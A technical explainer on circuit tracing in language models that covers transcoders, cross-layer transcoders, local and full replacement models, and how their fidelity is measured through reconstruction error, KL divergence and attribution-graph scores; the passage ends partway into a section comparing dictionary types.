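# Is the Fidelity of Replacement Models Improving Fast Enough to Justify Circuit Tracing?

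## What a replacement model is, and what the circuit-tracing bet assumes

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining how a language model arrives at a particular output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks from their internal computations. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the method in its current form in March 2025. A researcher trains a second set of components to imitate some of the model's own, replaces the originals with these imitations, and follows the computation through the resulting hybrid, which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) calls a replacement model. The imitations are easier to interpret than the parts they replace, but they are imperfect, so a finding about the hybrid may not hold for the model itself. The case for the method depends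 heavily on the expectation that the imitations will get better.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream.

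A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: for each token it computes a set of weights over that token and the ones before it, the attention pattern, and brings in a correspondingly weighted mixture of what those positions hold. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (these are the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write layer $\ell$ as

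$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream arriving at the layer, $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention and $h_\ell$ is the stream that leaves. The formula omits normalisation, a rescaling step. Because both parts only ever add, the final residual stream equals the starting vector plus the sum of every attention output and every MLP output. This is what makes replacement possible at all: any component that adds the same vector as the MLP leaves the rest of the model undisturbed.

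Neurons seem like the natural units to study, but they are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, a property known as polysemanticity. Barez and colleagues count a neuron as polysemantic only when it fires strongly for two distinct concepts and interventions on it change the model's behaviour on both. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept across many of them. If this is even roughly right, a wiring diagram of neurons would be close to unreadable, since every node would represent many concepts at once.

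### Autoencoders, transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

Researchers therefore used sparse dictionaries to look for better units. A sparse dictionary is an auxiliary network trained while the language model stays fixed. It maps a vector to a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero, and then maps back. Each entry of the long vector is called a feature and ideally stands for one readable concept. The dictionaries that matter here differ in what they take as input and what they predict.

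A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reads the model's activations at one place and reconstructs them. Its features describe what the model represents there, but not how an MLP turned its input into its output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain why this makes SAEs poorly suited to circuit tracing. An SAE feature is typically a dense mixture of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing a feature before the MLP to one after it means going through all of them. Gradients can measure the connection on one input, but they change with the input. For example, a gradient might show that a feature for Polish surnames helps activate a later feature on one sentence. It would not show whether English surnames would do the same, or whether the Polish feature fires on other sentences without the later one activating.

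A transcoder reads an MLP's input and predicts its output. Dunefsky and colleagues keep the SAE architecture and change only the training target, which lets the transcoder stand in for the MLP. Each feature's encoder vector determines how strongly it activates, and the feature adds its decoder vector, scaled by that activation, to the output. An earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one at the same token is its activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. Of these two factors, only the activation depends on the input. To cover a whole model, researchers train a per-layer transcoder (PLT) for each MLP.

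A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reads the residual stream at one layer and predicts contributions to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, with all its layers in training together. The motive is repetition. Models often carry or amplify the same information over several layers, which PLTs represent as a chain of near-identical features and a CLT can represent as a single one. Ameisen and colleagues compute the feature activations at layer $\ell$ as

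$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right).$$

Here $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ is the encoder matrix, with one row for each feature, and $\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$ is the list of feature activations. JumpReLU passes a number through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise outputs zero, so weak responses vanish. The decoder is

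$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'},$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ is the CLT's reconstruction of the true MLP output $\mathbf{y}^{\ell}$, and $W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the decoder vectors through which features at layer $\ell'$ write to layer $\ell$. A set of PLTs would keep only the term with $\ell' = \ell$.

Training minimises the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss adds up the squared error over all $L$ layers:

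$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\| \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} - \mathbf{y}^{\ell} \right\|^2.$$

The sparsity loss penalises active features:

$$L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c \cdot \left\| \mathbf{W}_{dec,i}^{\ell} \right\| \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right).$$

$N$ is the number of features in each layer, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the activation of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$, and $\mathbf{W}_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ is all of that feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. The penalty includes the decoder's length because a small activation with a long decoder vector has the same effect as a large activation with a short one. Since tanh rises steeply and then flattens out at 1, the penalty roughly counts active features. The constant $c$ sets how soon tanh flattens, and $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity weighs against accuracy.

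The two losses trade off against each other, so a reconstruction error means little without the sparsity at which it was measured. The CLT is trained only to match the original MLP's outputs using sparsely active features, and neither loss depends on how the MLP computes those outputs.

### Full and local replacement models

Two different objects go by the name of replacement model, and evidence about one does not transfer to the other.

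The full replacement model is the original model with every MLP output replaced by the transcoder's reconstruction and no correction for reconstruction error. Attention runs as usual on the resulting residual stream. An error at layer 3 therefore changes what attention and the transcoder read at layer 4, and the damage can compound through later layers. The transcoder also receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. Ameisen and colleagues trained their CLTs only on activations from the original model, but in the full replacement model, later layers read activations that earlier reconstructions have distorted. This is a hard test because one bad reconstruction at any layer can spoil the output.

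The local replacement model serves a single prompt. The researcher first runs the original model on that prompt and records every MLP output, every attention pattern and the denominators that the normalisation steps divide by. The transcoder then takes the place of the MLPs, the attention patterns and denominators stay frozen at their recorded values, and at every layer $\ell$ and token position $t$ the researcher adds back exactly what the transcoder got wrong:

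$$\mathbf{e}^{\ell}_t = \mathbf{y}^{\ell}_t - \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}_t.$$

The two models must now produce the same output. Both start from the same token vectors. At the first layer, the frozen attention adds what it added in the original model, so the transcoder receives the same input as when the researcher measured its error, and $\hat{\mathbf{y}} + \mathbf{e} = \mathbf{y}$. The residual stream leaving the layer is therefore the same in both models, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer up to the output.

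That argument holds however poor the transcoder is. Even if the transcoder always output zero, the replacement model would still match the original, because the error terms would supply every MLP output in full. A better transcoder increases the share of the computation that runs through readable features.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) points out that the error terms are specific to one input, so the local model behaves like the original only on that input. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther away. Even on that input, equal outputs don't establish that the two models use the same mechanisms. To check that, researchers perturb both models in the same way and compare the responses. Ameisen and colleagues call the degree of agreement mechanistic faithfulness.

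### An attribution graph for one prompt

What the freezing buys is linearity. Once attention patterns and denominators are constants, and the transcoder has bridged the MLP's nonlinearity, the input to any feature (before its threshold) is a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts of the local model. A researcher can draw these contributions as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms, and the scores of the likeliest next tokens. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

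$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every linear path between the two. Some of those paths run through attention, although the graph gives no account of why attention looked where it did.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) introduces the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight production model from October 2024, completes it with "Austin". Haiku might get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. The researchers used a CLT with 30 million features, grouped related features by hand, and found both routes in the graph. In the two-step route, Dallas features feed Texas features, while features for the word "capital" feed features that promote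 naming some capital. Both sets then feed features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut to the "Austin" features that bypasses Texas.

This describes only the replacement model, so the researchers intervened in Haiku itself to test whether it works the same way. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, had little effect on the name-a-capital features, and made the model output the capitals of other states. When the researchers instead suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, report the same pattern, including the shortcut, in Google's much smaller Gemma-2 (2B).

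The error terms appear in such a graph as error nodes. An error node has outgoing edges, because the vector it holds affects later features. It has no incoming edges, because nothing in the graph explains where that vector came from. If the Texas features had drawn most of their input from an error node at the Dallas token, the arithmetic would still have been exact, but the trace back from "Austin" would have stopped at Texas. Ameisen and colleagues give a real example, in which Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the features behind the refusal. The prompt was far from the text the CLT had trained on, but unusual prompts are a good part of what people want such a tool for.

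### What the bet assumes

Few people would work on replacement models if they expected no improvement on the present ones. Ameisen and colleagues expect further work to improve the approach's scores and make more of a model's behaviour understandable, either through steady refinement of CLTs or through a radically different way of decomposing the model. The circuit-tracing bet is that they are right, and that work done now will be worthwhile because the mismatch between replacement models and real ones will keep shrinking. The bet depends on three premises, any of which could be false even if the other two were true.

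One assumption of the circuit-tracing bet is that replacement models' error will keep falling with more features, more training and better architectures. Whether it does depends largely on what causes the error. Ameisen and colleagues attribute it partly to dictionaries too small to hold a feature for every concept the model might represent, which larger dictionaries can fix. But if some of what MLPs compute does not break into sparse features at all, some error will remain however large the dictionaries get.

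The bet also assumes that lower error means a closer match of mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues say this does not follow, because even a CLT with zero error on its training distribution might have learned a fundamentally different function, and the difference would show only on unusual inputs. They hope it helps to train on broad data and to match every layer's activations instead of the final output alone. In their own work, on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", PLTs gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, along with Copenhagen and Denmark features that kept reinforcing each other. The CLT collapsed the chain into features at layer 1 and did not show the mutual reinforcement. If the original model does contain that loop, the CLT's simpler graph is wrong about it, however small its reconstruction error. The joint account by Lindsey and colleagues raises a similar worry about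 arithmetic. Other researchers have evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry, but attribution graphs of the same task show lookup tables for particular combinations of inputs. Training pushes the dictionary to preserve information, but it can break up the geometry in the process.

Finally, circuit tracing assumes that the part of the computation the replacement model leaves unexplained does not include the mechanism a researcher is looking for. A small average error does not guarantee this, and some published results are already ambiguous as a result. Lindsey, Gurnee and their co-authors found features for a planned rhyme word in about half of the poems they investigated, and could not tell whether Haiku had not planned the other rhymes or the CLT had missed the features. Hanna and Ameisen found the same ambiguity in the Qwen-3 models. On a counting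 task, features for the answer "1" were common and features for larger answers were scarcer, either because the models treat small numbers specially or because the transcoders have gaps.

### Three yardsticks for "fast enough"

Progress can be real and still too slow, depending on what one holds it against.

The simplest way to measure progress is to check whether each new architecture or larger dictionary reconstructs the model with less error than the last, and whether the gains are shrinking. The comparison is fair only if the model and the sparsity stay the same, because letting more features fire can lower the error while making the graphs unreadable. Training compute also matters, since a CLT needs far more of it than PLTs with the same number of features.

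A harder test is whether fidelity keeps up with the growth of the models under study. A team that halves the error on a fixed model has still fallen behind if the models people worry about have meanwhile become even harder to replace faithfully. Hanna and Ameisen call their study of circuits in Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters the largest feature-circuit study on open models to date. The PyPI page for *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool for building attribution graphs, lists PLTs for Gemma-3 models of up to 27 billion parameters and a CLT for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. These releases extend coverage to larger models, but they don't establish that the transcoders are faithful.

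The last yardstick is how much fidelity each use requires, and this varies. A researcher who wants hypotheses can tolerate a lot of error, because experiments on the original model will rule out the wrong ones. Lindsey, Gurnee and their co-authors use their graphs this way. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) looks for structural patterns in attribution graphs that distinguish sound reasoning steps from faulty ones, which only requires the graphs to differ reliably between the two. An auditor who wants to certify that a model contains no hidden mechanism of some dangerous kind needs much higher fidelity, because a single opaque error node in the wrong place is enough to invalidate the certification. The joint account by Lindsey and colleagues lists as an open question which applications need precise mechanistic hypotheses at all.

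## How fidelity is measured

Researchers measure fidelity at several scales, from the output of one MLP to an entire attribution graph. All the measures in this section describe models running without perturbations, so mechanistic faithfulness needs separate perturbation tests. Because a transcoder can improve on one measure while getting worse on another, a claim that fidelity is improving is informative only if it specifies the measure and the text used.

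### Reconstruction error and sparsity

The most local measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU. A researcher feeds the transcoder activations from the original model and compares its output with what the MLP produced. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, a comparison of ways to enforce sparsity in CLTs, define it for layer $\ell$ as

$$\mathrm{FVU}^{\ell} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\|\mathbf{y}^{\ell} - \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}\|^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|\mathbf{y}^{\ell} - \bar{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}\|^2\right]},$$

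where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens and $\bar{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ is the mean MLP output at that layer. An FVU of 0 is perfect. An FVU of 1 is no better than outputting the mean on every token, and a bad enough transcoder can exceed 1.

Papers usually report fidelity as an average over layers, which can hide large differences between them. Zhuo and colleagues trained one CLT on Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model, with exactly ten active features in every layer. Its overall FVU was 27.64%, but FVU was about 5–12% in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Tracing a computation through the middle of that model therefore relies on a much less accurate transcoder than the average suggests.

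Ameisen and colleagues report a "normalized" reconstruction error instead: about 11.5% for their largest CLT on 18L, a small 18-layer research model, and 21.7% for their largest on Haiku. Whether these are FVUs depends on what they divided by, and the word "normalized" doesn't settle it. Dividing by the variance gives FVU. Another common choice is the mean squared length of the MLP output, and the two denominators differ by the squared length of the mean vector:

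$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\mathbf{y}\|^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\|\mathbf{y} - \bar{\mathbf{y}}\|^2\right] + \|\bar{\mathbf{y}}\|^2.$$

Dividing the error by squared length gives a figure no higher than FVU, and the two are equal only when the mean output is zero. If the mean vector made up a fifth of the squared length in Haiku, for instance, a normalised error of 21.7% would correspond to an FVU of 27.1%. In their joint account, Lindsey and colleagues specify "variance-normalized" error, which is the same as FVU. The figures from Ameisen and colleagues can be compared with one another, but a gap of a few points between them and an FVU reported elsewhere may come from the different denominators.

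Unusual tokens can distort FVU far more than that. In many models, the first token of a sequence has a very large activation. If one token in a hundred has an MLP output 30 times the usual length, and the transcoder reconstructs it perfectly but misses 30% of the variance on all the others, the overall FVU is only about 3%, because the outlier accounts for about nine tenths of the total variance. Zhuo and colleagues avoid this by discarding, in both training and evaluation, any token whose activation norm at any layer is more than 20 times the batch average. Nearly all the tokens they discard are first tokens.

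Reconstruction error needs to be read beside L0, the average number of active features:

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}\left(a_i^{\ell} > 0\right)\right].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 when feature $i$ at layer $\ell$ is active and 0 otherwise. Some papers report L0 for one layer instead of summing over layers, which makes the same dictionary look far sparser. The CLT with ten active features per layer has an L0 of 360 over the whole model. The largest 18L dictionary has an L0 of 88, or about five active features per layer across 17 layers, and the largest Haiku dictionary has an L0 of 235.

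### The rise in loss when a transcoder replaces one layer

FVU weights errors in every direction equally. But later layers depend heavily on some directions and are unaffected by others, so two transcoders with the same FVU can degrade the model's predictions by very different amounts. To measure this, researchers replace one MLP with the transcoder, leave the rest of the model unchanged and check how much worse the predictions get.

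The usual yardstick is cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The change in loss is

$$\Delta \mathrm{CE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p_M(x)}{p_R(x)}\right],$$

where $x$ is the actual next token, $p_M(x)$ is the probability the original model gave it, and $p_R(x)$ is the probability from the model with the transcoder in place. If the original gives the right token a probability of 0.5 and the altered model gives it 0.4, the loss on that token rises by $\log(0.5/0.4)$, or 0.22.

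Some MLPs matter more than others, so researchers often compare this rise with the rise from deleting the MLP's output altogether:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\Delta \mathrm{CE}_{\text{transcoder}}}{\Delta \mathrm{CE}_{\text{deletion}}}.$$

This ratio can make a transcoder look more faithful than it is. If deleting a layer raises the loss by 5, a transcoder that raises it by 0.1 recovers 98% of that loss, but an increase of 0.1 at every layer would add up to serious damage.

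Another weakness is that cross-entropy depends only on the probability assigned to the token that came next. The altered model can redistribute probability among the other tokens without changing the loss. It can also do better than the original on some tokens and worse on others, with little change in the average.

### Output agreement of the full replacement model

The full replacement model swaps every MLP at once and corrects nothing. To compare its predictions with the original's, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which covers the whole vocabulary. In its usual direction it is

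$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_M \,\|\, p_R) = \sum_{v} p_M(v) \log \frac{p_M(v)}{p_R(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over all possible next tokens and $p_R$ now belongs to the full replacement model. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. KL is also the rise in loss one would expect if the next token came from the original model's own predictions instead of from real text, so it measures fidelity to the model, including the model's mistakes.

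Top-1 agreement is cruder. It is the fraction of $N$ test positions at which both models rank the same token first:

$$\text{top-1 agreement} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left(\arg\max_v p_M^{(n)}(v) = \arg\max_v p_R^{(n)}(v)\right).$$

A small change in probability can make the two models disagree on the top token, while a much larger one may not. Suppose the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 45% and 40%, and the replacement model swaps those probabilities. The models disagree on the top token, but the KL divergence is only 0.006. If the original instead gives two tokens 90% and 10% and the replacement gives them 55% and 45%, the models agree on the top token, but the KL divergence is 0.29, about fifty times as large.

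One bad layer can also give poor results on both measures, even when the other layers are good. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also compute what they call softer measures from attribution graphs.

### Scoring an attribution graph

The local replacement model matches the original exactly, so its output does not measure the quality of the transcoder. The share of the graph's influence that comes from error nodes does vary.

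The calculation begins with the signed edge weights $A_{s \to t}$. Ameisen and colleagues take their absolute values and then divide each by the total entering the same target, so that the inputs to every node sum to 1:

$$\hat{A}_{t,s} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |A_{s' \to t}|}.$$

Rows of $\hat{A}$ are targets and columns are sources. Token nodes and error nodes have no inputs, so their rows contain only zeros.

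A source can also act through intermediate nodes. Its influence along one path is the product of the shares on that path, and summing over every two-step path gives the matrix product $\hat{A}^2$. Three-step paths give $\hat{A}^3$, and so on. Adding up paths of every length gives the indirect influence matrix:

$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I.$$

$I$ is the identity matrix. The closed form holds because multiplying $I + \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \cdots$ by $I - \hat{A}$ cancels everything except $I$. Edges run only forward through the model, so no path can loop and the sum has finitely many nonzero terms.

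$B$ describes a random walk backwards through the graph. The walk starts at the output $o$ and repeatedly moves from the current node to one of its inputs, with probability equal to that input's share, until it reaches a node with no inputs, which must be a token or an error node. The entry $B_{o,v}$ is the probability that the walk visits node $v$.

The replacement score is the probability that the walk ends at a token. In the notation of Zhuo and colleagues, who restate the definitions from the original method,

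$$\text{Replacement} = \sum_{e \in E} B_{o,e},$$

where $E$ is the set of token nodes. The rest of the probability, up to 1, belongs to walks that end at error nodes.

The completeness score looks at each node's immediate inputs. Let $F$ be the set of feature nodes, and let

$$f_v = \sum_{u \in E \cup F} \hat{A}_{v,u}$$

be the share of node $v$'s input that does not come from an error node. Completeness averages this share over the output and all the features, weighting each by its influence on the output:

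$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{o,v} f_v}{\sum_v B_{o,v}}.$$

The output itself enters both sums with a weight of 1.

Many graphs have several output nodes, one for each likely next token. Ameisen and colleagues average the influences across these nodes, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Zhuo and colleagues use only the top token. According to its PyPI page, *circuit-tracer* by default includes the most likely tokens until they cover 95% of the probability, up to ten tokens.

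### A worked graph

Take a graph with one token, one feature, one output and two error nodes. The output receives $+4$ from the feature and $-1$ from an error node. The feature receives $+1.5$ from the token and $+1.5$ from the other error node. After taking absolute values and normalising, the output gets 0.8 of its input from the feature and 0.2 from its error node, and the feature gets 0.5 from each of its two sources. The rows that matter are these:

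| Row | Token | Error into feature | Error into output | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\hat{A}$, feature | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| $\hat{A}$, output | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| $\hat{A}^2$, output | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| $B$, output | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The only path from the token to the output runs through the feature, so the replacement score is $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.40$. The other 0.60 comes from the two error nodes.

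For completeness, the output has a weight of 1 and gets 0.8 of its input from non-error nodes. The feature has a weight of 0.8 and gets 0.5 of its input from them. The score is

$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.8} = \frac{1.2}{1.8} \approx 0.67.$$

Completeness is higher because it counts the edge from the feature to the output as explained, even though half of what activated the feature is unknown. Ameisen and colleagues say this gives more "partial credit". The replacement score counts only paths that reach back to a token.

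The random walk gives an exact relation between the two scores. Completeness is the share of all the walk's steps that do not land on an error node. A walk lands on an error node at most once, because it stops there, and it does so with probability $1 - \text{Replacement}$. If the average walk takes $S$ steps, then

$$\text{Completeness} = 1 - \frac{1 - \text{Replacement}}{S}.$$

Here $S$ is 1.8, and $1 - 0.6/1.8$ is again 0.67. Since a walk takes at least one step, completeness is never lower than replacement, and the gap widens as paths get longer. In a graph where every node gets 90% of its input from non-error nodes, completeness is 0.9 at any depth, but replacement falls from $0.9^5$, or 0.59, when every complete path has five steps to $0.9^{10}$, or 0.35, when every complete path has ten.

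On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which 18L completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues found nearly equal completeness scores, 0.80 with a CLT and 0.78 with PLTs, but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. By the relation above, the average backward walk took about 2.0 steps in the CLT graph and 2.9 in the PLT graph. The two graphs lost almost the same share of influence to error at each step, so the PLT graph's replacement score was lower mainly because its walks were longer. Replacement is the more informative score for tracing a behaviour from the output back to the prompt, and it is also the one that will fall if larger models compute in longer chains.

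### What absolute values hide

A feature's real input is the signed sum of its incoming edges. Taking absolute values before normalising discards the signs, so large contributions that cancel each other still count in full.

Suppose a feature receives $+5$ from one earlier feature, $-5$ from another and $+1$ from an error node. Its net input is $+1$, the same as the error node's contribution, but the non-error share is 10/11, or 91%. The share can also be misleadingly low. If two error nodes contribute $+5$ and $-5$ and a feature contributes $+1$, the errors cancel out, but the non-error share is only 1/11, or 9%.

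Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative. In the example with two cancelling features, this would give a non-error share of 5/6, or 83%, and would remove inhibition from the calculation. Inhibition also poses a more basic problem, because graphs contain only active features by default. If the key step in a computation was switching a feature off, that feature does not appear in the graph, and even a perfect score would not reveal the omission. The scores also treat influence through frozen attention as explained, although the graph does not explain the attention pattern.

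### What pruning does to the scores

A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so researchers prune it before reading it. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total. They then keep the edges that carry about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and leaves about one edge in 500. They call both thresholds arbitrary, and *circuit-tracer* uses the same values by default.

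When they score a pruned graph, the pruned nodes count as error. The scores therefore fall as the graph gets easier to read. They give an example for a single acronym prompt:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness varies by 0.29 across the rows, even though the prompt is the same in each. A pruned score from one paper is not comparable with an unpruned score from another. Ameisen and colleagues use unpruned graphs for their averages across dictionary sizes.

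Fidelity scores also depend on how pruned features are counted. When Lindsey and colleagues remove a feature, they add its contribution to the error node at the same layer and token before taking absolute values, so contributions with opposite signs can cancel. For example, a target might receive $+1$ from a feature that stays, $+0.5$ from a feature about to be pruned and $-0.5$ from the error node. Error makes up 25% of the input before pruning and none of it afterwards, because the $+0.5$ and $-0.5$ cancel. Pruning usually lowers a score, but under this rule it can occasionally raise one with no change in the transcoder.

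Pruning also changes how to interpret L0. For a given final graph size, Lindsey and colleagues got the best replacement scores by training transcoders with roughly five to ten times as many active features as they wanted to keep, then pruning the rest. The L0 in a results table may therefore be several times the number of features per token left in the pruned graph.

Some tools use the same names for stricter quantities. *Neuronpedia*, a website that hosts attribution graphs, computes versions for the small subgraphs that users assemble by hand. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines these versions so that only influence through features the user has grouped counts as explained. A low score may simply mean that the user left out dull but necessary features, such as one for "this is a maths problem". Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score their own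 hand-drawn diagrams for that reason.

### How test prompts shape the numbers

Most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict, so a replacement model that completes common phrases and repeats names from earlier in the prompt can match the original model on a large share of them without capturing much of its computation. For their top-1 test, Ameisen and colleagues therefore kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

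The filter has opposing effects on top-1 agreement. Removing confident predictions lowers agreement, because distortion changes the top prediction more easily when its lead is small. Removing wrong predictions probably raises it, since a model that is wrong has often spread its probability over many candidates. The filter likely lowers agreement overall, but a figure of 50% with the filter applied is not an estimate for ordinary text.

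Zhuo and colleagues filter the prompts for their graphs more heavily. The original model must rank the correct token first but give it a probability below about 82% (a cross-entropy above 0.2). The token must also have a frequency below one in 10,000 in the pre-training text and must not appear earlier in the prompt. The last condition excludes simple copying, in which frozen attention can carry a token almost directly to the output, so the graph can score highly while explaining very little.

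Scores from different papers can differ widely even when the reconstruction error is similar. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a software library for training CLTs, reports explained variance of about 0.7–0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, or an FVU of 0.2–0.3. The replacement score is about 0.8 and completeness about 0.95. The best CLT from Zhuo and colleagues, trained on Qwen3-8B-Base, has a similar FVU of 0.27, but its replacement score is 0.617 and its completeness 0.902. The larger model, the choice of prompts and the number of active features could each account for some of the difference, but their effects can't be separated using the averages alone.

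Prompt length also affects the scores. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) applies both scores to unpruned graphs that use SAE features to explain whole turns of a conversation. Across 300 conversations, split evenly between two, four and six turns, both scores rise with the number of turns. The paper suggests that longer conversations may spread the computation over more feature nodes, or that token nodes may account for less of the influence, but it tests neither idea. Until someone tests them, a higher score on longer prompts is weak evidence of a better explanation.

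Graph scores also rest on few examples, because each graph takes a lot of computation to build. Ameisen and colleagues used 260 prompts, and Zhuo and colleagues used 100. That is enough to detect a large difference between methods, especially when every method gets the same prompts, but too few to draw conclusions from a difference in the third decimal place, such as the replacement scores of 0.577 and 0.578 that Zhuo and colleagues report for two of their CLTs.

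### When the measures disagree

The choice of measure matters more when comparing architectures than within a single one, where the measures often improve together. On both GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, Lindsey and colleagues found that reconstruction error and replacement score were highly correlated within each architecture, but the relationship differed between architectures. For example, skip connections lower reconstruction error without a matching gain in replacement score.

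They also ran an experiment that separates KL divergence from the other measures. They took PLTs with skip connections, trained on GPT-2 in the ordinary way, and fine-tuned them to reduce both the KL divergence between the original model and the full replacement model and the usual reconstruction error, summed over layers. They scaled the two objectives to carry equal weight. They hoped that training on the output would make the transcoders preserve whatever the rest of the model uses, and so make the error nodes less important.

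| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| FVU, average over layers | 0.226 | 0.23 |
| Replacement score | 0.723 | 0.705 |

KL fell by about 40%, so the replacement model became much more faithful by that measure. FVU barely changed. The replacement score, which the researchers had hoped to raise, fell slightly, and they did not pursue the method.

One possible explanation is that later transcoders learned to offset the errors of earlier ones, which can reduce KL because it depends only on the final output. The errors would then partly cancel in the output, but each would remain as large as before, and a score based on absolute values would count them all. Lindsey and colleagues do not test this. They suggest that reconstruction may have needed more weight or that a different end-to-end objective might work better. A drop of 0.018 on one small model is too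 little to show that KL and replacement scores conflict in general, but it does show that output agreement can improve a lot without any gain in how much of the computation a researcher can trace.

Differences in L0 can also make the measures disagree. Of the four CLT designs that Zhuo and colleagues compared, the one using JumpReLU had the worst FVU (32.17%) but the second-best replacement score (0.589). It also had the highest L0, with 452 active features per token against 360 or fewer for the others. Zhuo and colleagues attribute its replacement score to the extra routes these features gave the graph.

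## Comparisons between autoencoders, transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

Most of the evidence that replacement models have improved comes from studies that train two kinds of dictionary on the same language model and compare them. A new design can do better by reconstructing the MLPs with less error, using fewer active features, or producing attribution graphs that are easier to follow back to the prompt. The size of the improvement also depends on whether both designs had the same number of features, number of parameters or training budget.

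### Why autoencoders suit circuits badly

An SAE leaves the MLP in place, so a trace between SAE features has to pass through the MLP's neurons, and gradients measure the connection for one input only. Dunefsky and colleagues make the problem explicit by writing out the standard estimate, the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a gradient:

$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial \mathbf{y}}\,\frac{\partial \mathbf{y}}{\partial z}.$$

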